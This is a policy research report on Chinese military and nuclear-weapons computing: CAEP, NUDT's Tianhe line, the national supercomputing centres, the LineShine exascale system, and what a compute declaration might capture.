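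Nuclear powers that stopped testing rely on data from their earlier tests to check their warheads, Weitz notes in *Chinese Nuclear Testing Allegations*, a commentary for the Hudson Institute, a conservative think tank. China carried out 45 known tests between 1964 and 1996, and the United States well over a thousand, so China has much less of this data. This gives CAEP a strong reason to want better simulations but fewer measurements to check them against. Chinese scientists would also learn far more than American ones from each additional test, as NPR's *U.S. releases new details on alleged secret Chinese nuclear test* (2026) points out.

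On 6 February 2026 Thomas DiNanno, the US under secretary of state for arms control, claimed at the Conference on Disarmament in Geneva that China had conducted a test with a nuclear yield on 22 June 2020. He also accused China of preparing for tests with yields in the hundreds of tons, and of hiding its activity by "decoupling", which means exploding a device in a large underground cavity to muffle the shock. The Arms Control Association's *U.S. Accuses China of Nuclear Test, Preparations* calls this the first direct US accusation that China had violated its obligations as a signatory of the 1996 test-ban treaty. In 2019 the State Department had expressed only "concerns". Both countries have signed the treaty but neither has ratified it, and it is not in force.

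The public evidence is thin. Eleven days after the speech, Christopher Yeaw, an assistant secretary of state, said that a station in Kazakhstan had recorded a magnitude 2.75 event about 450 miles away at Lop Nur, China's test site. He said there was "very little possibility" that it was anything but an explosion. Ben Dando of NORSAR, a Norwegian organisation that watches for nuclear tests, told NPR that the mix of seismic waves was consistent with an explosion. But the signal was weak, only one station had recorded it, and he thought a natural event was still possible. The test-ban treaty's monitoring organisation had found two very small events 12 seconds apart and said it could not assess their cause with confidence from that data alone.

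China's foreign ministry called the claims "outright lies", according to NPR's *The U.S. claims China is conducting secret nuclear tests* (2026), and China's disarmament ambassador described them as a pretext for the United States to resume testing. Yeaw's complaint that China has made monitoring difficult is harder to dismiss. He said China had refused to allow seismic stations as close to Lop Nur as those the United States allows near its own site in Nevada, according to Tribune Chronicle's *US sheds light on its allegation of Chinese nuclear test* (2026). There may also be a disagreement about the rules. Jeffrey Lewis, an arms-control expert at Middlebury College, told NPR that the treaty does not define an explosion, and that China and Russia may read it as permitting very small chain reactions.

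The dispute was still open in late 2026. The Wall Street Journal, quoted in Political Wire's *Trump Officials Press China On Suspected Nuclear Tests* (2026), reported in September that the two governments had been quietly discussing China's arsenal and Washington's doubts about the test ban. On 30 September the US nuclear weapons agency set off conventional explosives underground to get better at detecting low-yield nuclear blasts, according to The Straits Times' *US says it conducted experiment* (2026). *U.S. Mimics "Decoupled" Nuclear Detonation By Blowing Up A Tunnel Conventionally* (Trevithick, 2026) links the experiment to the kind of testing that Washington accuses China of. In Shenzhen on 19 November, the US, Chinese and Russian leaders promised a dialogue on nuclear risks, but they set no date and announced no arms-control talks, according to The Korea Times' *Trump, Xi and Putin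 release 'peace declaration' from unprecedented summit* (2026).

Whether China has conducted a secret nuclear test may not much change CAEP's need for large computers. A test would give CAEP better data for its simulation codes, and without one it would depend more on those codes.

The academy's computing workload depends more on the kind of warheads China is building than on the number. Newsday reported that Marco Rubio, the US secretary of state, wrote in February that the stockpile had grown from the low 200s in 2020 to more than 600 warheads and would pass 1,000 by 2030. Digi24's *Problema celor trei corpuri*, a Romanian summary of a Wall Street Journal article, adds that some US researchers expect a new uranium enrichment plant in Sichuan to supply weapons. China's foreign ministry replied that it keeps its nuclear forces at the minimum that national security requires and does not seek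 an arms race. The extra warheads would add much to the computing only if they use new designs rather than copies of designs that China tested before 1996.

### CAEP's own machines, and other people's

CAEP has its own computers. Its 1997 Entity List entry named a Southwest Computing Center in Mianyang, and the Wall Street Journal reported in 2023 that the academy was still using American chips decades after that listing. In 2004, the Beijing institute began developing JASMIN, a software framework that helps scientists write fusion simulations for thousands of processors at once. Institutes do not usually build such software only for other organizations' hardware. No published specification of a current CAEP supercomputer has been found, so the academy's total computing power cannot be reliably estimated.

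BIS's 2015 notice linked the Tianhe machines, which are at outside centres, to nuclear weapons work but did not name the user. DatacenterDynamics' *UK Atomic Weapons Establishment gets new HPC nuke simulators* says that China "reportedly" ran weapons simulations on Tianhe-1A and Tianhe-2. This passing remark in a trade article about British computers may simply repeat the BIS notice, so it should not count as a second source.

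If BIS was right, the user was probably CAEP, because no other institution in China designs warheads. But the wording of the notice also covers research, so NUDT could have been doing its own.

It is also hard to say what work CAEP would send to a shared computing centre. The US laboratories run their most sensitive calculations on machines cut off from outside networks, and CAEP has good reason to do the same with codes that contain real warhead designs. A shared centre is better suited to problems without secret inputs, such as how a shock wave mixes two fluids or how a metal behaves under pressure. The results are useful for weapons but can also be published. The centre's operator might honestly believe that CAEP was doing basic physics.

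### AI research

COKI, a project that tracks open-access publishing, counts about 16,000 CAEP publications between 2000 and 2023, or nearly 700 a year. The count is not broken down by subject and stops before the recent surge in AI research, so it does not show how much of CAEP's work now involves machine learning.

The most natural use for AI in a weapons laboratory is the surrogate model, a neural network trained to imitate a slow simulation. Scientists run the full simulation perhaps several thousand times with different inputs and train the network on the results. The network can then approximate a new result in a fraction of a second. This suits the search for safety margins, which needs a great many runs. The Beijing institute has experience with something similar. One of its researchers was on the team that won the 2020 Gordon Bell Prize, a leading supercomputing award, for simulating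 more than 100 million atoms with a neural network in place of computationally demanding quantum calculations. The team used Summit, a US government supercomputer at Oak Ridge.

Training a surrogate takes little computing. A common rule of thumb for language models is that training takes about six operations per parameter (an adjustable number in the network) for each piece of data. By that rule, a network with 100 million parameters that processes a billion examples needs about 6 × 10^17 FLOP, which an H100 running at about a third of its 16-bit peak would finish in around half an hour. Networks that predict whole three-dimensional fields reuse their parameters many times and need far more computation, but even a thousand times as much would take one chip about three weeks. Most of the computing goes into producing the training data, which means running the original simulation in 64-bit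 arithmetic.

Fusion research also relies on simulation. CAEP has a laser fusion centre in Mianyang that aims to crush tiny fuel capsules with lasers, which involves some of the same physics as nuclear weapons. Laser shots are expensive, so there is little experimental data for training neural networks to predict their results, and simulations supply the rest.

Language models are the one area where CAEP's training could in principle become large, but it has little reason to train a large model itself. Chinese companies publish the weights (trained parameters) of strong models, and anyone can copy them onto an isolated network. Adapting a 70-billion-parameter model to a billion words or word fragments of technical text would take about 4 × 10^20 FLOP, or roughly six hours on 64 H100s at the same speed. Los Alamos took a similar route in 2025, when OpenAI agreed to install one of its finished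 models on a supercomputer there.

No known CAEP paper from 2025 or 2026 reports training a large model from scratch. This is weak evidence that CAEP doesn't train such models, since a weapons laboratory chooses what it publishes. A stronger reason to doubt that it does is that none of the uses above requires CAEP to train its own model. Negotiators would be wise to treat the academy's computers as mainly a physics resource, but still ask about their 16-bit speed, because any AI chips bought for simulation could also train AI models.

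## What does the National University of Defense Technology build and study?

NUDT trains officers and does military research, and since the early 1980s it has designed many of China's fastest computers. It has about 2,000 academic staff and 15,700 students, and its main campus is in Changsha, the capital of Hunan province. It is much more open than CAEP. Its engineers publish details of their processors, and in September 2026 it hosted cadets from the military academies of 15 countries for a week of lectures and practical work. *2026年“未来·军事科技”国际学员科技周在长沙举行* (王, 段 and colleagues, 2026), an article on the Chinese military's news site, lists the Tianhe supercomputer and the Beidou satellite navigation system among the university achievements that the cadets saw in person. A guided tour reveals little about who uses the supercomputer.

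### Who gives NUDT its orders

The university began in 1953 as a military engineering academy in Harbin and took its present name in 1978. The Central Military Commission manages it directly, according to *Trung Quốc dạy cách đưa AI vào kịch bản tác chiến*, an article about the university's teaching in the Vietnamese newspaper Tiền Phong. Xi Jinping chairs the commission, which commands China's armed forces.

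China's civilian ministries report to the State Council, the country's cabinet, in a hierarchy separate from the military's. The Ministry of Science and Technology can pay for a supercomputer, and the industry ministry can regulate data centres, but neither can order a military university to open its machine rooms. If either ministry signed a compute declaration, it would need the Central Military Commission's agreement to include NUDT's computers.

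China's Export Control Law of 2020 already connects the two hierarchies by giving powers to departments of both the State Council and the commission, and a declaration could copy that arrangement. Xi also leads the Communist Party, so he could settle the matter himself.

On 24 January 2026 the defence ministry announced investigations of Zhang Youxia, a vice-chairman of the commission, and Liu Zhenli, the chief of the joint staff, according to War on the Rocks, a US website on defence. Officers below them may now be warier of offering information to foreigners, but that is a guess.

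NUDT's staff are open about doing research for the military. In *时代楷模”王戟同志先进事迹巡回报告综述*, an article for the armed forces' newspaper, 张, 卫 and 许 (2026) report a doctoral student's memory of his supervisor, Wang Ji, who works on highly reliable software. Wang told him that the final purpose of research was to produce combat power and that publishing papers was only a step on the way. The article is meant to raise morale, so it shows what the military wants its scientists to believe, but not how they divide their time.

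### From Yinhe to Tianhe

In 1978 Deng Xiaoping assigned NUDT to build China's first supercomputer, and the computer scientist Ci Yungui led the design. The university finished the machine, Yinhe-1, in 1983. It could perform more than 100 million operations per second. A single H100 can perform about 340,000 times as many in double precision. Yinhe and Tianhe are both Chinese names for the Milky Way.

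| Machine | Year | Main processors | Double-precision speed | Host |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Yinhe-1 | 1983 | NUDT's own design | Over 100 million operations per second | NUDT, Changsha, where its engineers built it |
| Tianhe-1A | 2010 | Intel Xeon and Nvidia Tesla | 2.57 petaFLOP/s on HPL, 4.70 peak | Tianjin centre |
| Tianhe-2 | 2013 | Intel Xeon and Xeon Phi | 33.86 petaFLOP/s on HPL, 54.90 peak | Guangzhou centre |
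| Tianhe-2A | 2018 | Intel Xeon and NUDT's Matrix-2000 | 61.44 petaFLOP/s on HPL, 100.68 peak | Guangzhou centre |
| Tianhe-3 | Early 2020s | NUDT's MT-3000 | Reported in the exaFLOP/s range, no HPL result on the TOP500 | Planned for Tianjin |

In all the Tianhe machines, ordinary processors (CPUs) run the operating system and assign work, while accelerators, chips with many simple arithmetic units, do most of the calculation. NUDT's most important early contribution was the network that connected thousands of servers. In Tianhe-1A, which led the TOP500 in November 2010, NUDT connected American chips with its own network and used a small number of Chinese Feiteng CPUs for supporting work. Phytium, the Tianjin chip designer that BIS listed in 2021, sells CPUs from the same Feiteng line.

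Tianhe-2 was roughly 13 times as fast as Tianhe-1A on the HPL benchmark. *Conceptual and Technical Challenges for High Performance Computing* (2020) describes 16,000 nodes, each with two Intel Xeon CPUs and three Xeon Phi accelerators, for a total of 48,000 accelerators. Tianhe-2 reached about 62 percent of its peak speed on HPL and lost the rest mostly to waiting for data. Ordinary scientific programs usually reach a much smaller share of peak speed than HPL does.

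After the United States listed NUDT in 2015 and refused a licence for more Intel chips, the university replaced the Xeon Phis in Tianhe-2 with its own Matrix-2000 accelerators and kept the Intel CPUs. The upgraded machine, Tianhe-2A, had nearly twice the peak speed of the original.

The Changsha centre, which BIS listed in the same notice, had a smaller version of Tianhe-1A with a peak of about 1.3 petaFLOP/s. The public record therefore fits BIS's claim that all three centres housed Tianhe systems.

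### The exascale generation

*Eurolab-4-HPC Long-Term Vision on High-Performance Computing* (2018), a European planning document, repeats a forecast by Meng Xiangfei of the Tianjin centre that the exascale Tianhe-3 would use only Chinese parts, from the processors to the operating system, and be fully operational in Tianjin by 2020. *High Performance Computing for Geospatial Applications* (2019) describes NUDT's design as a mix of CPUs and digital signal processors. It attributes China's turn to domestic processors to American trade barriers.

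A digital signal processor is a chip that repeats the same arithmetic on a long stream of numbers. Engineers have long used these chips in radar and sonar, which may be one reason a defence university had the skills to design them. The MT-3000, the processor in the new generation of Tianhe supercomputers, combines 16 CPU cores with four clusters of signal-processing cores. Each cluster has 24 control cores and 384 accelerator cores, so the chip has 1,536 accelerator cores.

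*Bandwidth-Aware LLM Inference on Heterogeneous Many-Core Supercomputers* (2026) reports that the MT-3000 performs 45.4 billion double-precision operations per second per watt, 62 percent more than Nvidia's V100, a chip from 2017. That is close to the efficiency of Nvidia's much newer H100, launched in 2022, which reaches about 49 billion based on its published peak figures. These figures don't measure efficiency in 16-bit arithmetic, which matters most for AI. A prototype system with a peak of 12 petaFLOP/s reached 80 percent of that, or about 9.6 petaFLOP/s, on the HPL benchmark.

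A machine with a peak of 1 exaFLOP/s would have to be more than 80 times as large. Published accounts put Tianhe-3's peak near that speed, but its operators have not submitted a result to the TOP500. Outsiders know some Chinese exascale systems only from scientific papers.

Tianhe-3's location is also unclear. The original plan put it in Tianjin, but in December 2023 the Guangzhou centre unveiled a system called Tianhe Xingyi, which some accounts describe as the same computer. If they are separate machines, NUDT has supplied two very large systems since the listing.

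Electricity use could help settle this. At 45.4 billion operations per second per watt, a machine with a peak of 1 exaFLOP/s would need about 22 megawatts for its processors alone, before memory, networking and cooling. The original Tianhe-2 drew about 18 megawatts without its cooling. A new load of 22 megawatts or more should be visible in a city's grid connections, which inspectors could compare with a declared location.

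### A military design in a civilian centre

NUDT, a military university, designed the Tianhe-2 supercomputer and assembled it in Changsha. The 863 Program, a national high-technology fund, paid for the project along with the government of Guangdong province and the city of Guangzhou. The machine then went to the National Supercomputing Center in Guangzhou, a civilian facility that runs it and gives time to outside users.

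The ministry got a computer at the top of the world rankings, the province and the city got a facility that could attract research and industry, and NUDT got the money and the reason to build at a scale that a university budget would not have covered. The arrangement also fits military-civil fusion, the government's effort to make civilian and defence institutions share technology, people and facilities. According to the Australian Strategic Policy Institute (ASPI), Hu Jintao promoted the policy in 2007, and Xi later raised it to a national strategy and took personal charge of the commission that directs it. The first Tianhe machines predate Xi's changes, so the policy probably strengthened existing cooperation rather than creating it.

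The Tianjin centre is the clearest case of mixed military and civilian control. Its governing council has included members from NUDT, departments of the city's economic development zone and the local district government. Hunan University, a civilian institution, manages the Changsha centre. People also move between NUDT and the centres. Lu Yutong, for example, helped design Tianhe-2 at NUDT and later became director of the Guangzhou centre.

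The owner of a machine may therefore not be the one who controls it. The bodies that paid for it presumably own it, and the centre manages day-to-day access. But NUDT knows the network, the accelerators and the software that programs need to use them. When Tianhe-2 needed new accelerators, Guangzhou could not simply have bought substitutes, because Intel's were unavailable and any other chip would have needed new hardware and software around it. A centre that depends on NUDT in this way has good reason to give it computing time if asked. Confirming this inference would require contracts or access logs.

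A compute declaration that required only the owner and operator might accurately list a city, a province and a civilian centre for the Guangzhou machine but omit NUDT, the military university that designed it. An extra field for who designed, maintains and can remotely access the system would reveal NUDT's role. Negotiators could also reasonably put this question to a civilian ministry, which can ask its own centre who services the computer even though it cannot question NUDT.

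Computers on NUDT's own campus are harder to account for. The university needs prototypes to test new designs, smaller clusters for staff and students, and possibly isolated machines for secret work. The campus can also temporarily house very large machines. In June 2013, Tianhe-2 took first place on the TOP500 while it was still in Changsha, and the organisers announced that it would be installed in Guangzhou by the end of the year. A declaration that covered only the civilian centres would have omitted it that summer.

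### AI research for the battlefield

NUDT's published AI research focuses on helping commanders and controlling unmanned weapons. The best-known recent example is a software agent for battalion headquarters staff, who direct several hundred soldiers. Bo Huang of NUDT and colleagues described the agent in the Chinese journal *Command Control and Simulation* in March 2026, according to CW Pakistan's *China Deploys Battlefield AI Command System That Outperforms Human Commanders* (2026).

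The agent combines a large language model with incoming battlefield data and a changing map. It looks for unknowns that could decide whether a mission succeeds, which officers call critical information requirements. In a simulated landing on a defended beach, the agent detected an enemy armoured battalion moving, compared the movement with military doctrine and identified that the location of the enemy's reserves was unknown. It then proposed sending scouts to find them.

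News reports differ on how much the software did by itself. La República's *China prueba una IA militar que toma decisiones en combate* (2026) describes it as assigning the scouts, while Digi24's *Inteligența artificială militară a Chinei i-a depășit pe comandanții umani* describes it as making a recommendation. The second version is more likely because, according to War on the Rocks, articles in the armed forces' newspaper regularly insist that a human commander keeps the final authority.

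The developers tested the agent with five military experts who had served an average of 12 years. CW Pakistan reported that the agent let the command team complete its cycle of observing, deciding and acting 43 percent faster than before, although the article's headline credited the software with beating human commanders by 43 percent in speed. Under simulated jamming, the agent recalled vital information with more than 90 percent accuracy, which the human commanders could not match. Computers are good at remembering messages, but this is only a small part of commanding troops.

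The trial was a weak test because it used only five experts and one scenario, especially since the people who built the system also ran the trial. DonanımHaber's *Çin, Tayvan simülasyonunda yapay zeka komutanını sınadı*, a Turkish report, adds that the team trained the agent only for beach operations and had not tested it widely in cities or mountains. The agent also has a "cold start" problem because it relies on records of a commander's past decisions, and a new commander has few.

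The news reports do not identify the language model or the hardware. An agent for a single headquarters need not use much hardware. A model with 70 billion parameters takes up about 140 gigabytes in 16-bit form, which fits in the memory of two H100s. A battalion also moves and may lose communications, so a small server in a vehicle would be more useful than a connection to a supercomputer in Guangzhou.

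Experiments at NUDT have tested radio signals that AI shapes to resist jamming. *‘New form of war’* (2026), a South China Morning Post article reprinted by the Malaysian newspaper The Star, describes an April paper on AI in electronic warfare that cites the experiments. The paper's lead author, Li Fukai, works at another defence institute. Under strong jamming, the error rate fell from 1 in 100 to 1 in 10,000, and the amount of data getting through rose by nearly 300 percent. These are laboratory results, and the article doesn't identify the computers used or any army unit that has the equipment.

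Since 2022, NUDT has also offered a course in the theory and practice of AI to postgraduate engineers who don't specialise in it. In a July 2026 journal article, a group from the university argued that the lessons were too remote from combat, Tiền Phong reported. They proposed organising the course around unmanned warfare, with exercises such as training a simulated group of drones to surround a valuable target. An online platform already lets students draw maps, choose forces and set their AI programs against each other. The group also wanted classes on the legal limits of autonomous weapons and on the weaknesses of AI, including biased data and vulnerability to cyberattacks.

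Drone exercises of this kind mostly use reinforcement learning, in which a program improves by trial and error in a simulator. The neural networks can be small, and much of the computing goes into running the simulated battles. A declaration that covered only large AI training runs would probably leave out this work, despite its clear military purpose.

Language models can run on NUDT's supercomputer hardware. The 2026 paper that describes the MT-3000 is about inference, which means using a finished model to produce answers, and focuses mainly on memory. A model has to read nearly all its parameters for each word fragment it produces. Reading a 70-billion-parameter model from memory that delivers 200 gigabytes per second, a typical speed for servers, takes about 0.7 seconds. The H100's memory is roughly 17 times as fast. The MT-3000 has only small amounts of fast memory on the chip and uses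 slower, ordinary memory outside it, so programmers have to spread a model over many processors and plan carefully what each one holds. The paper shows that researchers want to run language models on Tianhe machines, but its topic is general and it is not evidence that the armed forces do so.

### What is in service

Nobody outside the Chinese armed forces has confirmed that a unit uses an NUDT language model in operations. The closest claim concerns the battalion agent. According to CW Pakistan, its developers wrote that they had built it into a command information platform that can support a battalion. The software may still be on trial, and the platform may never have left a test site. Digi24, drawing on the South China Morning Post, says only that the army has reportedly adopted the system. Several outlets carried the story in April, but they were repeating one paper and one newspaper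 article, so they add little evidence.

Tenders, the military's public requests for bids, are better evidence of what it wants to buy. Three researchers at Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology reviewed thousands of them from the past three years, according to The Decoder's *Thousands of procurement documents show how China's army wants to weaponize AI*. They found requests for drone swarms that pick out and track targets, AI to help commanders make decisions, and tools for making deepfakes. Many had short deadlines, which suggests that the buyers wanted quick, cheap experiments. The study covers the whole army, so it shows that NUDT's research topics match military demand, but not which of the university's projects anyone has bought.

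The largest gap in the evidence on NUDT is its hardware. Сизов (2026), in *Китайські військові підтверджують провідну роль штучного інтелекту у майбутніх війнах*, relays a Bloomberg finding that at least seven university laboratories that support the Chinese military had tried to get advanced Nvidia chips. It names Beihang and Northwestern Polytechnical, but not NUDT. A tender or delivery record that names NUDT and gives a number of chips would be better evidence of the university's AI computing than any of its published papers on command software.

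## Who runs the National Supercomputing Centers, and who uses them?

Universities and local governments run most of China's National Supercomputing Centers. The national government is involved mainly through the Ministry of Science and Technology, which approves each centre before construction and sends experts to inspect it afterwards. The centres' customers include weather forecasters, drug researchers and very probably weapons designers, but no centre is known to publish a full customer list.

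### Counting the centres

China had six national supercomputing centres in July 2019, according to *Supercomputing centers unveil new engine for innovation in China* (2019), a report by the state news agency Xinhua. The Ministry of Science and Technology approved the first, in Tianjin, in May 2009, and Shenzhen, Jinan, Changsha, Guangzhou and Wuxi followed. The ministry approved a seventh, in Zhengzhou, in April 2019 and added it to the national centres it administers after an inspection, according to Zhengzhou University's *Zhengzhou National Super-computing Center officially approved* (2021).

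These are the seven centres on the Entity List. The newest, in Zhengzhou, passed its expert acceptance review on 31 October 2020, according to CnTechPost's *China's seventh supercomputer center passes acceptance with 100 PFlops* (2020), and BIS listed it a little over five months later.

Chinese sources often describe newer centres in Kunshan, Chengdu and Xi'an as national too, which would make ten. No official total from after Zhengzhou joined has come to light, so that number is uncertain. None of the three is among the centres that BIS listed in 2015 and 2021. The ministry issues the approvals, so it must know the total, which is probably one of the easiest facts to establish through a compute declaration.

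### Owners and machines

Several bodies usually share a centre. The Guangzhou centre's founders were the province, the city, NUDT and Sun Yat-sen University, a civilian institution, according to Sun Yat-sen University's *The National Supercomputing Center*. NUDT also designed the Guangzhou centre's computers and has had seats on the Tianjin centre's council.

Hunan University built the current machine in Changsha using NUDT technology, according to Data Center Dynamics' *Changsha supercomputing center launches 200 petaflops Tianhe supercomputer*. The province counted it as a key construction project, and a vice-governor attended the launch on 9 October 2022, according to the Hunan Provincial Government's *Next-generation "Tianhe" Supercomputing System Starts Operation in Changsha* (2022). Data Center Dynamics also published a launch photograph showing Chen Jinbao, a vice-president of NUDT.

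| Centre | Who set it up or runs it | Main machine | Double-precision speed | What the public has |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tianjin | Council including NUDT and local government | Tianhe-1A (2010); planned home of Tianhe-3 | 2.57 petaFLOP/s on HPL (Tianhe-1A) | TOP500 results for the old machine only |
| Shenzhen | Science ministry set it up in 2009 | LineShine (2025) | 2.198 exaFLOP/s on HPL | Full TOP500 entry |
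| Jinan | Also known as Shandong Computing Center | Sunway BlueLight (2011) | 0.80 petaFLOP/s on HPL | TOP500 results until June 2018 |
| Changsha | Hunan University | New-generation Tianhe (2022) | 200 petaFLOP/s peak | Peak speed and power, no TOP500 result |
| Guangzhou | Province, city, NUDT and Sun Yat-sen University | Tianhe-2A (2018); Tianhe Xingyi (2023) | 61.4 petaFLOP/s on HPL (Tianhe-2A) | TOP500 results for Tianhe-2A; no benchmark for Xingyi |
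| Wuxi | Tsinghua University, by most accounts | Sunway TaihuLight (2016) | 93.0 petaFLOP/s on HPL | TOP500 results for TaihuLight; nothing official on its successor |
| Zhengzhou | Zhengzhou University | System accepted in 2020 | 100 petaFLOP/s peak | Peak speed; assessment by Chinese experts |
| Kunshan, Chengdu, Xi'an (not listed) | Unconfirmed | Unconfirmed | Unconfirmed | No official figures found |

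The machines at Wuxi and Jinan belong to Sunway, China's other long line of home-designed supercomputers. *2018 年中国高性能计算机性能 TOP100 排行榜* (Sun, Yuan and colleagues, 2018), a Chinese ranking, credits Wuxi's TaihuLight to the National Research Center of Parallel Computer Engineering and Technology. The same body built Jinan's BlueLight, according to TOP500's *National Supercomputing Center in Jinan*. Other accounts credit TaihuLight to the Jiangnan institute in Wuxi, the military computing institute that BIS listed in 2019. The two may be one organisation or close partners. Either way, military designers have probably supplied at least five of the seven listed centres.

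TaihuLight led the TOP500 four times in 2016 and 2017. It has 40,960 processors, each with 256 small cores that do the arithmetic and 4 larger ones that manage them. It reached 74 percent of its peak speed on HPL, but only 0.3 percent on HPCG, a benchmark in which processors spend most of their time waiting for data from memory, as they do in many scientific programs.

After TaihuLight and Tianhe-2A, the centres mostly stopped submitting new machines to the TOP500 list. The Guangzhou centre unveiled Tianhe Xingyi in December 2023 without a benchmark result. Data Center Dynamics' *China unveils Tianhe Xingyi supercomputer* reported that it was said to double the performance of Tianhe-2. According to Asia Times, the centre's deputy director, Chen Zhiguang, put the machine's "general computing power" at about five times that of Tianhe-2A. TechRadar's *The most powerful machine yet assembled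 on Earth* reports that The Next Platform, a trade publication, had estimated its HPL performance at 1.57 exaFLOP/s.

Doubling Tianhe-2A's HPL result gives about 0.12 exaFLOP/s, so the highest of these figures is about 13 times the lowest. Some of the gap may come from different definitions, since Chen may have counted only the ordinary processors and not any accelerators. OceanLight, Wuxi's unofficial successor to TaihuLight, has an estimated peak of 1.5 exaFLOP/s. That estimate also reached a TechPowerUp forum thread from The Next Platform, so the two estimates are not independent.

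### LineShine

In June 2026 the Shenzhen centre submitted its new machine, LineShine, to the TOP500, where it ranked first, ahead of El Capitan at the US weapons laboratory in Livermore. It was the first Chinese system to lead the list since TaihuLight. LineShine was still first in the next list, published on 16 November, and TOP500 (2026) noted that no other big Chinese system had appeared. China had 18 systems on that list and the United States had 163, according to Xinhua's *Chinese supercomputer LineShine retains top spot in latest TOP500 ranking* (2026).

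LineShine's TOP500 entry lists 2.198 exaFLOP/s on HPL, about 80 percent of its peak of 2.736, and a power draw of 42.2 megawatts. It does roughly eight and a half times as much HPL work per unit of energy as TaihuLight, which drew 15.3 megawatts. LineShine also ranked first on HPCG, although its score of 22 petaFLOP/s is less than 1 percent of its peak.

LineShine's hardware development began in 2023, according to Jack Dongarra (2026) in *Report On The Chinese LineShine System*. Dongarra, who co-founded the TOP500, told Xin (2026), in *China's LineShine beats US El Capitan in Top500 supercomputer rankings*, that no machine built only from CPUs had reached exascale before. In machines with separate accelerators, such as the Tianhe series, moving data between the CPUs and accelerators takes time and makes programs harder to write. Each of the 304 cores in LineShine's processor, the LX2, has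 its own units for multiplying matrices. Programs still have to manage memory carefully, since each LX2 has only 32 gigabytes of fast memory in its package and 256 gigabytes of slower memory outside.

This design's weakness is lower-precision arithmetic. An LX2 is only four times as fast in 16-bit arithmetic as in 64-bit, while an H100 is about 29 times as fast. LineShine's 16-bit peak is therefore about 11 exaFLOP/s. It came fourth on HPL-MxP, the mixed-precision benchmark, with 7.92 exaFLOP/s, 3.6 times its HPL score, according to TOP500's *LineShine Debuts at No. 1*. El Capitan reached 16.7 exaFLOP/s, 9.2 times its HPL score.

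The TOP500 relies on figures that operators submit, and LineShine's figures agree with each other. HPL solves a large set of equations, and LineShine solved about 37.6 million of them. This takes about two-thirds of the cube of that number, or 3.6 × 10^22 operations. Lockwood, an engineer who keeps public notes on supercomputers, puts the run at 16,181 seconds, which works out to 2.198 exaFLOP/s. Storing the equations takes about 11 petabytes, which fits in the 13 petabytes of memory that Dongarra reports. Someone could invent consistent numbers, but researchers have also submitted 14 papers on work done with LineShine for Gordon Bell prizes, and six of them reached the finals.

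The HPL run used 22,680 nodes. Lockwood counts 23,552 in the machine but notes that published descriptions of its full size disagree. The power figure is a "level 1" measurement, the least strict kind, which lets an operator measure part of a machine and estimate the total from that.

Less is known about who makes the chips. The TOP500 entry names Shenzhen Cloud Computing Center as the manufacturer, but the Entity List gives that name as an alias of the Shenzhen centre, and Lockwood lists it among the centre's English names. Dongarra writes that the processor's manufacturer and production process are "not stated". The Shenzhen centre calls the LX2 self-developed and says it contains China's first domestically made high-bandwidth memory, according to China Electronics News (2026).

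Jon Peddie Research's *China's LineShine tops the TOP500 and it did it without GPUs* attributes the chip to Huawei. ITPro's *A Chinese supercomputer just secured first place on the Top500 list* (2026) repeats this but cites only Jon Peddie Research, so the two count as one source. The most likely foundry is SMIC, China's largest chip manufacturer, though nobody has documented an actual chip. Tom's Hardware's *China tops the Top500 with a CPU-only supercomputer, ending El Capitan's reign* identifies SMIC by elimination, because the Taiwanese foundry TSMC cannot take the order and China cannot buy the most advanced chipmaking machines.

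The centre has a good reason not to name the foundry. Footnote 4 can also apply to Chinese foundries, so naming this one could identify a company that had broken the rule.

LineShine's chief designer is Lu Yutong, the Tianhe-2 designer who moved from NUDT to the Guangzhou centre. She now directs both the Guangzhou and Shenzhen centres and is a professor at Sun Yat-sen University, according to Shenzhen Government Online. Her career explains where some of the expertise came from, but it doesn't show that NUDT was involved in LineShine.

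The Shenzhen centre published all this by choice, five years after BIS listed it. For one machine, it has disclosed most of what would go in the first four fields of a compute declaration: the site, the operator, the type and number of chips, and the power. It has named fields of research but not its users. The other centres may not do the same. Submitting a machine that will rank first in the world brings prestige, but a centre with a less impressive machine, or with chips whose origin is awkward, would get much less prestige for the same risks.

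### How the centres share out computing time

A supercomputing centre normally divides a machine among many users. Each user gets an account, uploads a program and its data, and requests a number of nodes for a number of hours. Scheduling software places the request in a queue and starts the job when enough nodes are free. Centres usually charge according to how much hardware a job uses and for how long, though a research grant or partnership may cover the cost.

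LineShine's 22,680 nodes can supply about 199 million node-hours a year. Dongarra describes one application in which researchers screened 10 trillion possible drug compounds in 22.6 hours on 20,480 nodes. The run occupied most of the machine for nearly a day but used only about 0.2 percent of the node-hours available in a year.

Universities often get computing time through joint research. In April 2025, staff from the Wuxi centre and an official from the city's science bureau met scientists from Xi'an Jiaotong-Liverpool University to discuss work on atmospheric models and nanomaterials, according to the university's *Research Collaboration* (2025). Companies also buy time. *China's blacklisted supercomputer organisations* (South China Morning Post), published after the 2021 listings, mentions commercial users as well as genome mapping and weather forecasting.

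Since about 2024 the science ministry has also backed an online marketplace, the national supercomputing internet, which sells computing time and software from many centres. Cao Zhennan, who helps lead a national research centre for high-performance computers, compared it with the shopping sites JD.com and Taobao. Yang, in *国产算力,撑起AI产业脊梁*, reports that by the end of 2025 it had served over a million users and offered more than 7,200 products. The marketplace exists partly because many centres had idle machines whose hardware and software did not suit customers. Buyers include a small commercial weather forecaster in Beijing and a laboratory in Zhengzhou that designs antibody drugs, according to the news site Huanqiu.

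The marketplace handled 1.03 million jobs on its busiest day, too many for staff to check the purpose of each by hand. A centre that sells through an intermediary may also know less about its final users than one that contracts with them directly, although the marketplace should have the account records.

The marketplace has its own hardware in Zhengzhou, which appears to be separate from the national centre that Zhengzhou University built there. This "core node" reached 60,000 AI chips in April 2026, according to the Henan Provincial Government's *China launches largest AI4S computing cluster with 60,000 chips* (2026). Sugon, the server maker that BIS listed in 2019, made the accelerator cards, and their number had doubled in two months, according to Chik's *China doubles 'AI for science' computing scale in 2 months*.

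Cao claimed that the node's computing power equaled a fifth to a quarter of China's total for 2025. This is hard to believe if he meant AI computing. Huanqiu reported a national total of 1.88 million petaFLOP/s at the end of March 2026. To supply a fifth of that, each of the 60,000 chips would have to be about six times as fast as an H100 in 16-bit arithmetic. He may have been comparing the node with a much narrower total, such as China's double-precision supercomputing capacity.

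AI companies are also becoming customers. Li Bin of Sugon said in July that leading Chinese developers had completed full pre-training runs on about 10,000 cards of the company's 100,000-card system, according to China Securities Journal (2026). He added that no model had yet been able to use all 100,000.

### Why one machine can do such different work

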